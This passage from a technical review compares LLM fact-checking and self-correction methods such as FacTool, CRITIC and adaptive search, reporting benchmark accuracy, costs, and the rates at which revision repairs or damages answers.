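*OpenFactCheck* measured the time and cost of checking 765 claims. FacTool with GPT-3.5 took about half an hour and cost $14.70, or roughly two cents per claim. Factcheck-GPT took 7.7 hours and cost $39.90. It used GPT-4 and a search service that charged 15 times as much per query as FacTool's. FacTool was faster largely because it sends many requests at once.

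Loki used about 7,300 tokens per claim and FacTool about 2,200, but Loki was faster, averaging 8.3 seconds to FacTool's 12.4. FacTool's times varied so much that a few very slow claims probably raised its average. These prices and times date from 2024, so the number of searches and model calls is a better guide to what the same procedures would cost now.

### Does searching again help?

Some later tools that check individual claims search step by step, as CRITIC does, whereas FacTool writes all its queries in advance. SAFE, from Wei and colleagues' *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), runs a series of searches for each fact. FIRE lets the model decide after each search whether to give a verdict or search again.

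Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested whether this kind of adaptive search improves verdicts. They used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (claims written to be difficult for checkers) and 100 from AVeriTeC (real-world claims). Qwen 3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, controlled the searches and judged the claims. The judging step received at most eight passages, however long the search lasted.

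The simplest procedure searched once, using the claim as the query. The others worked as follows:

- The gate asked the model whether the evidence was sufficient and allowed up to two further searches.
- The ledger planned up to three questions, searched for each, and followed up on those still open.
- The dependency controller put the answer to one question into the next query, for example finding a company's founder and then searching for that person's birthplace.
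- The agent chose its own searches and decided which passages to read.

Each procedure ran on small sets of evidence that human annotators had selected. All except the dependency controller also ran on the full collections of 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for the two FEVER datasets and 72,768 archived web documents for AVeriTeC. The table gives accuracy on FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, in that order.

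| Procedure | Small stores (%) | Full collections (%) | Model calls per claim, small stores | Model calls per claim, full collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 81.0 / 74.2 / 65.0 | 62.0 / 57.0 / 36.0 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Gate | 81.0 / 68.8 / 65.0 | 65.0 / 55.9 / 34.0 | 2.1–2.5 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Ledger | 81.0 / 69.9 / 64.0 | 63.0 / 57.0 / 37.0 | 4.4–4.6 | 4.6 |
| Agent | 80.0 / 66.7 / 65.0 | 66.0 / 51.6 / 42.0 | 4.3–7.2 | 7.7–10.9 |
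| Dependency controller | 67.0 / 51.6 / 45.0 | not run | 7.9–9.8 | not run |

In the small stores, a single search returned all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The adaptive procedures had almost nothing left to find, so making two to nine times as many model calls unsurprisingly brought no consistent gain. The small stores were meant to show what goes wrong after the evidence has been found.

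### Errors with the evidence in hand

With a single search, the system got 62 of those 228 claims wrong, and in 56 of these errors the judging step had the complete evidence. The most common error, made 34 times, was to answer "not enough information" when the evidence settled the claim. In 33 of those cases the evidence was complete. The model itself gave no definite verdict in 15 of the 33. In the other 18 it gave one, but automatic rules overruled it.

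One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions, and the model correctly reasoned that this refuted the claim but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. A rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because it found no supporting passage. The rule correctly detected a contradiction between the verdict and the evidence, but following the model's assessment of the passage would have given the correct answer.

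Another rule applied to claims that report what someone said, which it detected by words such as "said" and "declared". It treated "35% of revenue goes to states" as reported speech because "states" can be a verb. This rule overrode ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. On AVeriTeC, the rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. Always answering "refuted" would have got 66 right.

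These mistakes weren't peculiar to one small model. Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical evidence to ten models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. Every one of them sometimes ended with "not enough information" on claims labelled supported or refuted, for between 17 and 82 of 215 such claims, and the 9-billion-parameter model did so least. Eight of the ten produced verdicts that contradicted their own reading of the passages. (That test used an earlier prompt, and nobody checked whether its evidence was complete.)

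FacTool has no such rules, so if a similar contradiction occurred, the user would get a wrong "true" or "false", as happened with ChatGPT's verdict on fortune cookies.

### Searching the full collections

When the system had to search the full collections, its accuracy with a single search fell, for different reasons, by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC.

On the two Wikipedia sets, the system got 101 of the 128 supported or refuted claims right with either the small stores or the full collection. It did worse with the full collection only on claims labelled "not enough information", where correct verdicts fell from 49 to 14 out of 65. The small stores often contained nothing about the subject of such a claim, but Wikipedia usually had something, and the model then gave a definite verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether some of those verdicts were justified.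 A test with only true and false claims, like FacTool's, would not have shown this drop.

On AVeriTeC, the system recognised 20 of the 66 refuted claims when it searched the full collections, down from 42 with the small stores. The small stores contained answers written by human annotators, while the full collections contained raw web pages and lacked many of the cited ones. The model had harder material to read and more of it to search, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

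This time, further searching could have helped, because the single search had missed part of the evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims. However, the gate and the ledger completed the evidence for at most three more claims in each set. On AVeriTeC, the agent scored 6 points higher than a single search (95% interval −3 to +15). On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2% and a single search scored 55.7%, though the agent made almost nine model calls per claim.

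Differences of a few points mean little here. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the single search on the full collections, 32 of the 293 verdicts changed, even though the model received the same input for all but one claim. In a later run with a more stable setup, the gate improved results by 1 to 4 points but used more than twice as many model calls.

This is reasonable evidence against running repeated searches when a small model checks single claims. The evidence is weaker for current leading models, which may write better follow-up queries and make better use of the results. The researchers had also used the 293 claims while developing their system, and the collections were closed and contained no documents planted to mislead the system.

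The result also does not carry over directly to CRITIC. Many of CRITIC's test questions require finding one fact before looking up the next, and the dependency controller was meant for this situation. It did badly largely because the small model often failed to complete the controller's many steps in the required format, and each failure counted as an error.

### Newer checkers and older scores

*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) splits the search between two agents, one using Wikipedia and the other the live web. Each gives a verdict, reads the other's answer and may write a new query. The debate ends early only if the agents agree and their answers score well enough on relevance and on support from the evidence. Otherwise, a third agent decides after the last round. Jeong and colleagues report accuracy up to 5.5% higher than that of a debate system that retrieves evidence only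 once, at the start. This is more encouraging for repeated search than the results above, but Tool-MAD also differs in its tools and in how it reaches a verdict, so the gain can't be credited to the extra searches alone.

The scores for FacTool and Loki are from tests with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so they aren't reliable estimates of the error rates of a checker built today. Better models may avoid many of the reading mistakes, but they can't use a page that the search doesn't return.

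### Comparing FacTool and CRITIC directly

No published study seems to run FacTool and CRITIC on the same data. A fair comparison would give both systems the same underlying model, search access, budget and answers to check.

Some answers should be short, which suits CRITIC, and others long, which suits FacTool. Human annotators would need to mark every error in the original text, including any that FacTool's extraction step skips. They would also need to check the reference answers. Gou and colleagues examined HotpotQA answers that still counted as wrong after CRITIC's revision and found that 49% involved ambiguous, inaccurate or outdated labels.

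Equal search access means both systems receive the same kind of text, either snippets or page extracts, from a search index frozen on one date. Equal budgets matter because FacTool's searches increase with the number of claims, while CRITIC's are capped. Testing each system with several limits on searches and tokens could show whether one does better when the limits are low.

The outputs also need a common form. After FacTool labels the claims, the same model could rewrite the response using FacTool's proposed corrections. Annotators who don't know which system produced which text would count the errors repaired and the correct statements damaged. They should count refusals to answer separately, since CRITIC sometimes refuses when it finds too little evidence. Comparing these texts with one version revised without any tool and another revised after a single plain search would show how much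 each design adds.

Such a test would have to be much larger than FacTool's original one. Distinguishing a system that catches 80% of false claims from one that catches 70% takes roughly 290 false claims, or fewer if the two tend to catch the same ones. If 5% of claims are false and a response contains 4.7 claims on average, testers would have to label more than 1,200 responses. They should also run each system more than once, given how many verdicts changed when Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the same search.

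## Revising the answer: CRITIC's loop and its gains

Chern and colleagues didn't score FacTool's suggested corrections, so their paper doesn't show how many were right. The experiments with CRITIC do measure the effects of revision, which can correct a wrong answer or make a right one wrong.

### The loop

Call the question x, the model M and the answer after i revisions yᵢ. CRITIC then works as follows:

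1. The model answers from memory: y₀ = M(x).
2. It uses a tool and writes a critique of the answer: cᵢ = M(x, yᵢ, tool results).
3. If the critique accepts the answer, the loop ends and returns yᵢ.
4. Otherwise the model writes a new answer from the question, the old answer and the critique: yᵢ₊₁ = M(x, yᵢ, cᵢ). The loop then returns to step 2, unless it has reached the maximum number of rounds.

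Every call also contains a prompt with worked examples. In this scheme, the model receives only the latest answer and its critique from earlier rounds, so in round three it could return to an answer it rejected in round one.

The experiments used a slightly different stopping rule. For questions, Gou and colleagues allowed up to three rounds and stopped earlier if the answer stayed the same for two corrections in a row. In their main results, they applied corrections to every answer, including those that were right from the start. For example, the model rewrote the dance-class program described earlier straight after declaring it correct.

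The delay grows linearly with the number of rounds. Correcting a maths program twice takes about twice as long as writing it. The rounds must run one after another, whereas a method that draws many independent answers can draw them all at once. Gou and colleagues found that two or three rounds brought most of the benefit, and that even one was useful.

### Gains on three sets of questions

Gou and colleagues tested CRITIC on 500 random questions from each of AmbigNQ, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and compared it with two other ways of improving an answer. Self-consistency has the model write ten step-by-step answers and takes the most common one. ReAct has the model search while it works out the answer, instead of afterwards as CRITIC does. They scored the answers by word-overlap F1.

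| Method | ChatGPT: AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | text-davinci-003: AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 64.3 | 79.2 | 42.8 | 58.6 | 74.5 | 46.1 |
| Revised without search | 67.3 | 79.9 | 46.1 | 58.3 | 74.7 | 46.1 |
| CRITIC | 74.9 | 81.7 | 52.9 | 64.9 | 80.6 | 50.5 |
| Self-consistency | 65.4 | 81.3 | 47.0 | 58.5 | 74.5 | 47.5 |
| ReAct | 64.8 | 69.8 | 50.2 | 61.2 | 71.6 | 47.9 |
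| ReAct, then CRITIC | 72.2 | 81.8 | 50.0 | 66.2 | 79.5 | 50.2 |

ChatGPT gained 7.7 points on average with CRITIC and 2.3 when CRITIC ran without the search engine. Without search, the prompt stayed the same and the model had to make up the evidence itself. The older text-davinci-003 gained 5.6 points with search and nothing without it.

Search accounts for about 70% of ChatGPT's gain in question answering, while the interpreter accounts for only about a fifth of its gain in maths. This makes sense because a search can return a fact the model doesn't have, whereas an interpreter only returns the result of running a program the model has already written.

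With 500 questions, a difference of less than about three points could easily be chance. That applies to ChatGPT's 2.5-point gain on TriviaQA and to CRITIC's 2.7-point lead over ReAct on HotpotQA. On TriviaQA, CRITIC and self-consistency are effectively tied: CRITIC is 0.4 points ahead on F1 and 0.3 behind on exact match. The gains of about ten points on AmbigNQ and HotpotQA are too large to be chance. (Some exact match scores, such as 72.9%, are impossible with exactly 500 questions, since each question is worth 0.2 points. A few questions were probably missing from some runs.)

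ChatGPT did surprisingly badly with ReAct on TriviaQA, scoring 9.4 points lower than when it answered from memory. The search tool returned at most 400 characters from one page, which may often have been worse than what the model already knew. Running CRITIC on ReAct's answers brought the score back up to 81.8.

Gou and colleagues write that CRITIC works better with more powerful models. Their comparison of ChatGPT with text-davinci-003 fits this, but their results for the open LLaMA-2 models don't, because the largest model gained least. The mean gain was 7.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 10.4 for the 13-billion one and 6.3 for the 70-billion one. Most of the exact match scores for LLaMA-2 are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that these runs used only 200 questions, so the order of the three models is uncertain. The need for search is clearer, because four of the five models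 gained practically nothing without it. The three LLaMA-2 models changed by −0.5, +0.1 and −0.7 points when they couldn't search.

### The oracle setting and rejection sampling

Gou and colleagues also report results for the oracle setting, where CRITIC revises only wrong answers. This raised ChatGPT's mean gain from 7.7 to 12.4 points and text-davinci-003's from 5.6 to 10.3.

An oracle makes a revision method look better than it is in two ways. First, right answers are never revised, so revision can't damage them, as Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption*. Second, lucky guesses count as successful corrections. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that if the repair rate stays constant and no right answers are damaged, accuracy approaches 100% with enough rounds, however low the repair rate is. For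 example, a model that named a random city in each round would eventually name the right one, and the oracle would then end the revision.

Gou and colleagues compared the oracle version of CRITIC with rejection sampling to separate the effect of the critiques from that of extra attempts. In rejection sampling, the model writes several new answers from scratch, without critique or search, and only the answer that best matches the reference is scored. Both methods use the reference answers. Each cell gives the F1 of CRITIC with an oracle, then that of rejection sampling.

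| Model | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 79.9 / 72.6 | 86.6 / 87.1 | 56.9 / 55.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 71.8 / 67.6 | 83.7 / 79.4 | 54.5 / 54.3 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 62.3 / 54.9 | 64.1 / 64.7 | 37.2 / 41.5 |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 67.4 / 59.8 | 67.2 / 80.3 | 40.2 / 49.1 |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 79.6 / 73.4 | 80.7 / 83.7 | 52.2 / 58.1 |

The paper discusses only the top two rows, where CRITIC beats rejection sampling in exact match by an average of 3.3 points with ChatGPT and 4.5 with text-davinci-003. Gou and colleagues conclude that critiques guide the model to better answers than fresh attempts would. But rejection sampling has the higher F1 in 7 of the 15 comparisons, including TriviaQA with ChatGPT and both TriviaQA and HotpotQA with every LLaMA-2 model. Its lead on TriviaQA is 13 points with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model.

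CRITIC scores 4 to 8 points higher on AmbigNQ with every model. A possible explanation is that the models had often memorized the facts needed for TriviaQA and could produce them on another try, while AmbigNQ more often required facts they hadn't learned. A critique of a wrong answer might also keep a weaker model close to that answer, which starting afresh avoids.

The more recent *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found more support for critiques, though it made a different comparison. It tested small open models with and without a separate critique step before each revision. The step helped in most settings and seemed most useful for the weaker models.

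### Repairs and damage on the question sets

A net gain doesn't show how many right answers CRITIC changed to wrong ones. Gou and colleagues don't publish those counts for question answering, but comparing their scores with and without an oracle gives an estimate. The oracle version revises only wrong answers, so its whole gain comes from corrections. The gap between its score and ordinary CRITIC's is therefore an estimate of the right answers lost.

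On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's exact match score was 72.9% before revision, 80.9% after revision with the oracle and 75.1% after revision without it. This implies that revision repaired 8.0% of all answers and damaged 5.8%. The same calculation gives these rates for all three sets.

| ChatGPT, exact match | First answers right | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8% | 37% | 15% |
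| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 30% | 8% |
| HotpotQA | 32.7% | 17% | 12% |

Both estimated rates are probably too high, because the oracle presumably stops revising an answer once it is right, while ordinary CRITIC may revise it again and make it wrong. On the maths collection GSM8K, the same method would give about 150 repaired answers and 75 damaged ones, compared with actual counts of 117 and 41.

Even so, the estimates explain why CRITIC achieved so little on TriviaQA. It corrected almost a third of the wrong answers, about 40 in 500 questions, but it also made about 29 right answers wrong. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones by nearly three to one, so breaking a small share of them offset most of the gain. A net gain of 11 from about 70 changes could easily be due to chance.

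### What still went wrong on HotpotQA

Gou and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 HotpotQA cases by hand to see why answers failed before and after CRITIC. The percentages are shares of the answers that automatic scoring marked wrong, not of all questions.

| Reason for the failure | First answers | After CRITIC |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misread facts | 36% | 7% |
| Faulty reasoning | 5% | 10% |
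| Answer to a different question | 9% | 7% |
| Refusal for lack of evidence | 2% | 12% |
| Empty or unfinished answer | 18% | 5% |
| Right first answer wrongly changed | – | 10% |
| Acceptable answer, but an ambiguous, wrong or outdated reference | 29% | 49% |

These figures are shares of failures, so one category can grow just because others shrink. Reasoning errors doubled from 5% to 10% of failures, but that doesn't mean CRITIC made the model reason worse. The drop in invented or misread facts is too large to be explained this way, since such errors affected about 21% of all questions at first and at most about 4% after CRITIC.

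The refusals are partly a success. The model was asked how many of the 23 track and field titles at the 1904 Olympics went to Americans. It first answered 22, but the reference answer was 21. It then ran five searches, found only that the United States had won 231 medals overall, and said it didn't know. Both responses scored zero, although most users would prefer a refusal to a wrong number. Refusing would have made the result worse if the first answer had been right.

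The model can change a correct answer to a wrong one even when a search confirms the original. Another question asked for the city of the conference in which the Tennessee Volunteers football team plays. The model correctly answered Birmingham, Alabama, where the Southeastern Conference has its headquarters, and a search confirmed the location. In its critique, the model then rejected the answer, saying it gave the location of the headquarters instead of what the question asked for, and changed it to Knoxville, where the team itself plays.

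A bad critique can also lead to an answer that scores as right. The model was asked whether Badly Drawn Boy or Wolf Alice had more instruments per person, and first chose Wolf Alice. It then found a list of four musicians who had played with Badly Drawn Boy, and read this as a ratio of four instruments to one person. It derived a ratio of one to one from a similar list of Wolf Alice's four members. The revised answer, Badly Drawn Boy, matched the reference, and Gou and colleagues present the case as a correction of faulty reasoning. The revision counts as a repair even though the evidence didn't support it, like the change of screenwriter in the film example.

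### When revision helps

Repairs and damage have to be weighed against each other, and the balance depends on how many answers are right at the start. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the repair rate and d the damage rate. Revision turns a share (1 − p)r of all answers from wrong to right, and a share pd from right to wrong. The net gain is

(1 − p)r − pd.

This is positive only if r > p(r + d), or

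p < r / (r + d).

ChatGPT's initial accuracy on GSM8K (p) was 72.5%. CRITIC corrected 117 of the 363 wrong answers (r = 32.2%) and made 41 of the 956 correct answers wrong (d = 4.3%). At these rates, corrections and new errors would balance at an initial accuracy of 0.322 / (0.322 + 0.043), or about 88%. Sampling error alone gives this estimate a range of about 84% to 91%.

If the model started at 95% accuracy and the rates stayed the same, CRITIC would repair 1.6% of all answers and damage 4.1%, lowering accuracy by about 2.5 points. Reitich shows that to break even, the repair rate has to be 3 times the damage rate when 75% of the first answers are right, and 19 times when 95% are. At 95%, even repairing every wrong answer can't make up for a damage rate above 1 in 19, or 5.3%.

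If the repair and damage rates stay the same in every round, repeated revision moves accuracy towards the break-even point, r / (r + d), whatever the starting accuracy. Yang and colleagues derive this limit and show that each round closes a share r + d of the remaining distance. With a repair rate of 30% and a damage rate of 8%, three rounds would cover about three quarters of the distance, which fits the finding that most of CRITIC's benefit came early. Yang and colleagues' predictions closely matched the results of five rounds of revision in eight models, but they tested only revision without outside feedback. With CRITIC, the rates may well change from round to round, since the errors that survive a search are likely to be the harder ones.

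### Stronger models have different rates

The 88% figure is for ChatGPT in 2023, with one prompt and one set of problems. A stronger model would change r and d as well as p, and not necessarily in CRITIC's favour. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked models to correct their own maths solutions without tools. GPT-3.5 repaired 45 of its 168 errors (27%), while a far more accurate DeepSeek model repaired 5 of its 30 (17%). Li suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper mistakes. With only 30 DeepSeek errors, the difference could be due to chance, but it shows why it isn't safe to assume that a stronger model will have a higher repair rate.

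Zhang (2026) measured revision without tools in 29 open models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* The table shows four of those results alongside CRITIC's, with break-even points calculated from the published counts. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Model and task | First answers right | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even point | Change in accuracy |
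|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with CRITIC, GSM8K | 72.5% | 32.2% | 4.3% | 88% | +5.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91% | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |

The small Llama model had by far the highest damage rate but also the largest gain, because it started with so few right answers. Phi-4 damaged only one in forty of its right answers, but its accuracy started just above its break-even point and ended slightly lower. On BoolQ, OLMo repaired a much smaller share of its errors than the large Llama model but still did better, because it left right answers unchanged.

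The 25.5-point gain calls for some caution, since 17.4% is a very low starting score for school maths. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that a second pass can raise scores by fixing an answer's format without changing its content. This could also partly explain ChatGPT's large gain on the table-based maths problems without an interpreter.

### Fewer repairs or less damage?

Outside evidence can help by raising r or lowering d, and work on speech recognition suggests that the second effect can be larger. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) had models correct their own transcripts of speech from three collections. Working from the text alone, the models introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the transcripts that had none. When they also had the audio, this fell to between 1% and 3%, although some of these figures rest on few transcripts. The models also made slightly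 fewer repairs with the audio, so its main effect was to make them change less.

CRITIC's search results may protect right answers in the same way. The published scores are not enough to test this, because Gou and colleagues give no oracle result for the version without search. Without that result, readers can't separate the wrong answers this version corrects from the right answers it makes wrong.

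Revision can also break more correct answers when the model is given unreliable additional material. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also contained text that another model had written to help, it broke 100. A similar problem appeared when *ExeCRE* (2026) tested code revision with the newer models GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. An earlier method called ConTested left programs less accurate than they were before revision, possibly because the same model both wrote and corrected the tests that guided the changes.

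The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for reconsidering the same BoolQ answers, and all five lowered accuracy on average. A neutral instruction did the least harm, and pressing the models to switch answers increased new errors more than corrections. In CRITIC, Gou and colleagues ask the model what the problem with the answer is, which presumes that there is one. They acknowledge that other prompts might give other results, but they report no test of a neutral one.

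### Revising only suspect answers

A detector could choose which answers to revise, combining FacTool's approach with CRITIC's. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, roughly FacTool's rates for factual claims with GPT-4, and CRITIC revises only the flagged answers, with the same repair and damage rates as on GSM8K. At a starting accuracy of 95%, revision would then raise accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of lowering it by 2.5, and the break-even point would rise from 88% to almost 98%.

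This optimistically assumes that CRITIC is no more likely to damage flagged correct answers than unflagged ones. A misleading search result that causes a false alarm may also cause a wrong revision. In the worst case, every correct answer that CRITIC would damage is flagged, so the filter prevents no damage but still blocks a fifth of the repairs.

Zhang got mixed results with filters of this kind, which used only signals from the first answer. For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers selected by the filter raised it to 86.0%. For a larger Qwen model on a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the filter prevented the entire gain. A filter therefore has to be tested for each model and task against both revising every answer and revising none.

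## Whether models act on correct feedback

Even when CRITIC's search finds the right page, the model can still fail to correct its answer. Revision also uses searches and model calls that could have gone into a better first answer. A gain over the first answer therefore doesn't show that the model uses correct information well, or that revision was the best use of those searches and calls.

### The argument over self-correction

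Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested revision without tools. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of 200 problems. On CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

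Earlier papers had reported gains of about 7 and 15 points on these two collections, but they had used the right answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues used the right answers in the same way, they also got large gains, and GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Random guessing would do almost as well, because each question has only five options. Making two different guesses among the remaining four options whenever the first answer was wrong would fix half the errors and reach 87.9%.

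Huang and colleagues also objected to comparing methods that use different numbers of model responses. In one popular method, several copies of a model debate an answer. On GSM8K, a debate that used nine responses scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine separate responses scored 88.2%.

A weak first prompt can also inflate the gains from revision. One of Self-Refine's tasks was to write text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them. Revision then raised the share of concepts included from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement into the first prompt, the first draft included 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

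They don't direct these criticisms at CRITIC. They cite it as evidence that models check and correct their answers better with search engines and calculators, and as an earlier sign that revision helps much less without outside feedback.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the literature up to May 2024 and largely agreed. They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself in general tasks through prompting alone, but they concluded that correction works where reliable external feedback is available. They saw producing the feedback as the bottleneck, because they thought models could revise well once they had it. Later experiments have challenged the claim that models revise well with feedback.

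### Was CRITIC's first answer good enough?

Kamoi and colleagues consider a test of correction fair only if the first answer is as good as the available resources allow. By this standard, RARR's test is unfair because RARR searches the web only when revising, although the model could have searched before answering. They classify CRITIC's test as fair and list the version of CRITIC without tools among the negative results.

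The label suits CRITIC's maths experiments, where the interpreter already runs the program that produces the first answer, but not its main question-answering experiments. Kamoi and colleagues list web search as part of CRITIC's first answer on HotpotQA, but in those experiments the model answered from memory and searched only afterwards, as RARR does. Their description fits only the extra runs in which CRITIC revised answers from ReAct, which searches while answering.

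In those runs, with ChatGPT, CRITIC's revisions added 7.4 points to ReAct's F1 on AmbigNQ but nothing on HotpotQA. With text-davinci-003, they added 5.0 points on AmbigNQ and 2.3 on HotpotQA. On TriviaQA, ReAct's answers were too poor to count as the best available starting point. CRITIC can therefore improve an answer that already used search, but on HotpotQA most of its benefit seems to come from searching at all rather than from searching after answering.

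Searching after drafting an answer is still useful because, as Kamoi and colleagues point out, the draft can supply queries that would be hard to write without it. The search for the Hertfordshire fire chief is an example.

### Spending the effort on the first answer

Gou and colleagues compared CRITIC with majority voting on general-knowledge questions but not on maths problems. Huang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison for maths. In their test on GSM8K, voting over three responses raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%, a gain of 5.8 points, and voting over nine responses gained 11.5 points. CRITIC gained 5.7 points on the same collection, using an interpreter and up to four corrections.

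The two experiments used different prompts, and the model wrote solutions in words in one and programs in the other. Voting on the results of several programs might help more or less than voting on solutions in words. Still, these figures are no evidence that repairing one program works better than writing a few more solutions.

CRITIC does better against voting on questions that need facts, because more samples can't supply a fact that the model never learned. With ChatGPT, it clearly beat voting on AmbigNQ and HotpotQA.

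Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) made a broader comparison in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies*, testing five ways of using tools with four models. Every method had the same Google search or calculator. RARR and the researchers' own Check & Fix revise a finished answer. Check & Fix searches for each reasoning step and corrects it if the results don't support it. The other three methods use the tool while the model is writing its answer. The researchers also tested three kinds of prompts without tools, because removing the tool from a tool method may not give the best way to solve a problem without one.

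Tools didn't improve results overall. In 10 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the method with the best average score used no tool.

| Dataset | What it tests | Models (of 4) that did best with a tool |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 0 |
| DROP | Questions about numbers in a paragraph | 0 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 3 |
| MuSiQue | Questions that need one fact to look up the next | 3 |

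Many of these wins were small, and each experiment ran only once for a given number of worked examples. But the split between the datasets matters for CRITIC, because tools usually helped on MuSiQue, the dataset closest to HotpotQA.

On the two knowledge datasets, revising a finished answer with search clearly beat searching while writing it. This supports CRITIC's approach of answering first and checking afterwards, and is consistent with CRITIC's better results than ReAct. But revising used many more tokens. With the largest model, Check & Fix processed about ten times as many prompt tokens as the baseline without tools and generated four times as many answer tokens.

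Jacovi and colleagues didn't test CRITIC, so their result can't overturn its measured gains, even though one of their models, text-davinci-003, also appears in the CRITIC paper. It does call into question the comparison between CRITIC and its own version without tools, because they warn against that kind of baseline. The comparison between CRITIC and voting is more informative.

On the knowledge datasets, about 60% of the sampled errors in tool-assisted answers began with a bad query and 10% with a bad search result. In the other 30%, the model used the tool correctly but then drew a wrong conclusion, so better search would not fix those errors.

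### Feedback from someone who knows the answer

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out bad feedback as the reason models fail to correct their answers. When a model answered a question wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback using the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. A filter masked the final answer if the feedback revealed it. The first model then tried again, given all its earlier attempts and the feedback, for up to ten rounds.

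The models tested were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, and three versions of Llama. Accuracy improved mostly in the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below what a model would have reached by using all the good feedback. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, even the best models ended 15–25% short of that target. The set has only 30 problems, so the gap is roughly five to seven problems.

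After ten rounds, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with detailed feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it solved 96.5% with detailed feedback and about 86% without it.

The lower GPQA figure may be the most informative in the paper. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that ruled out each rejected option would get every question right by its fourth attempt, without knowing any science. Maverick had ten rounds and still missed one question in seven. On other multiple-choice sets, the researchers saw models return to the same one or two options even after being told those options were wrong.

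OpenAI's o4-mini classified the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 96% of a sample. Depending on the task, it attributed 63% to 100% of the errors to Claude's failure to act on clear and accurate feedback. On TriviaQA, it attributed 72% to this failure and another 25% to faulty feedback.

For factual questions, this test probably exaggerates the problem. An accurate hint that withholds a name may be useless to a model that has never learned the name. CRITIC's search doesn't mask anything, and a good result often states the answer. In another respect the test was too lenient, because it used an oracle setting, in which models can't change right answers to wrong ones.

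Jiang, Zhang and colleagues couldn't explain the resistance. It didn't depend on how confident the model was in its first answer, how familiar the subject was or how many steps the problem needed, and different models kept failing on different questions. They got somewhat better results by having the model write 25 new answers, removing any it had already tried, and picking one of the rest at random, though this is closer to resampling than to revision.

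### Exact reports of what is wrong

When a model fails to correct a factual error, it is hard to tell whether it ignored the feedback or lacked the knowledge to act on it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, avoided this problem by using tasks that need no factual knowledge. The model had to write a text with an exact number of words, with certain words in certain places, or with a set number of sentences that also followed rules about their length or wording. After each draft, a program gave the model a complete and correct list of the remaining violations, such as "12 words too long". The model had eight revisions to satisfy all the rules at once.

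The 19 models ranged from 17.4% to 99.8% in average success. The table gives some of them.

| Model | Exact length (%) | Required words (%) | Sentence rules (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
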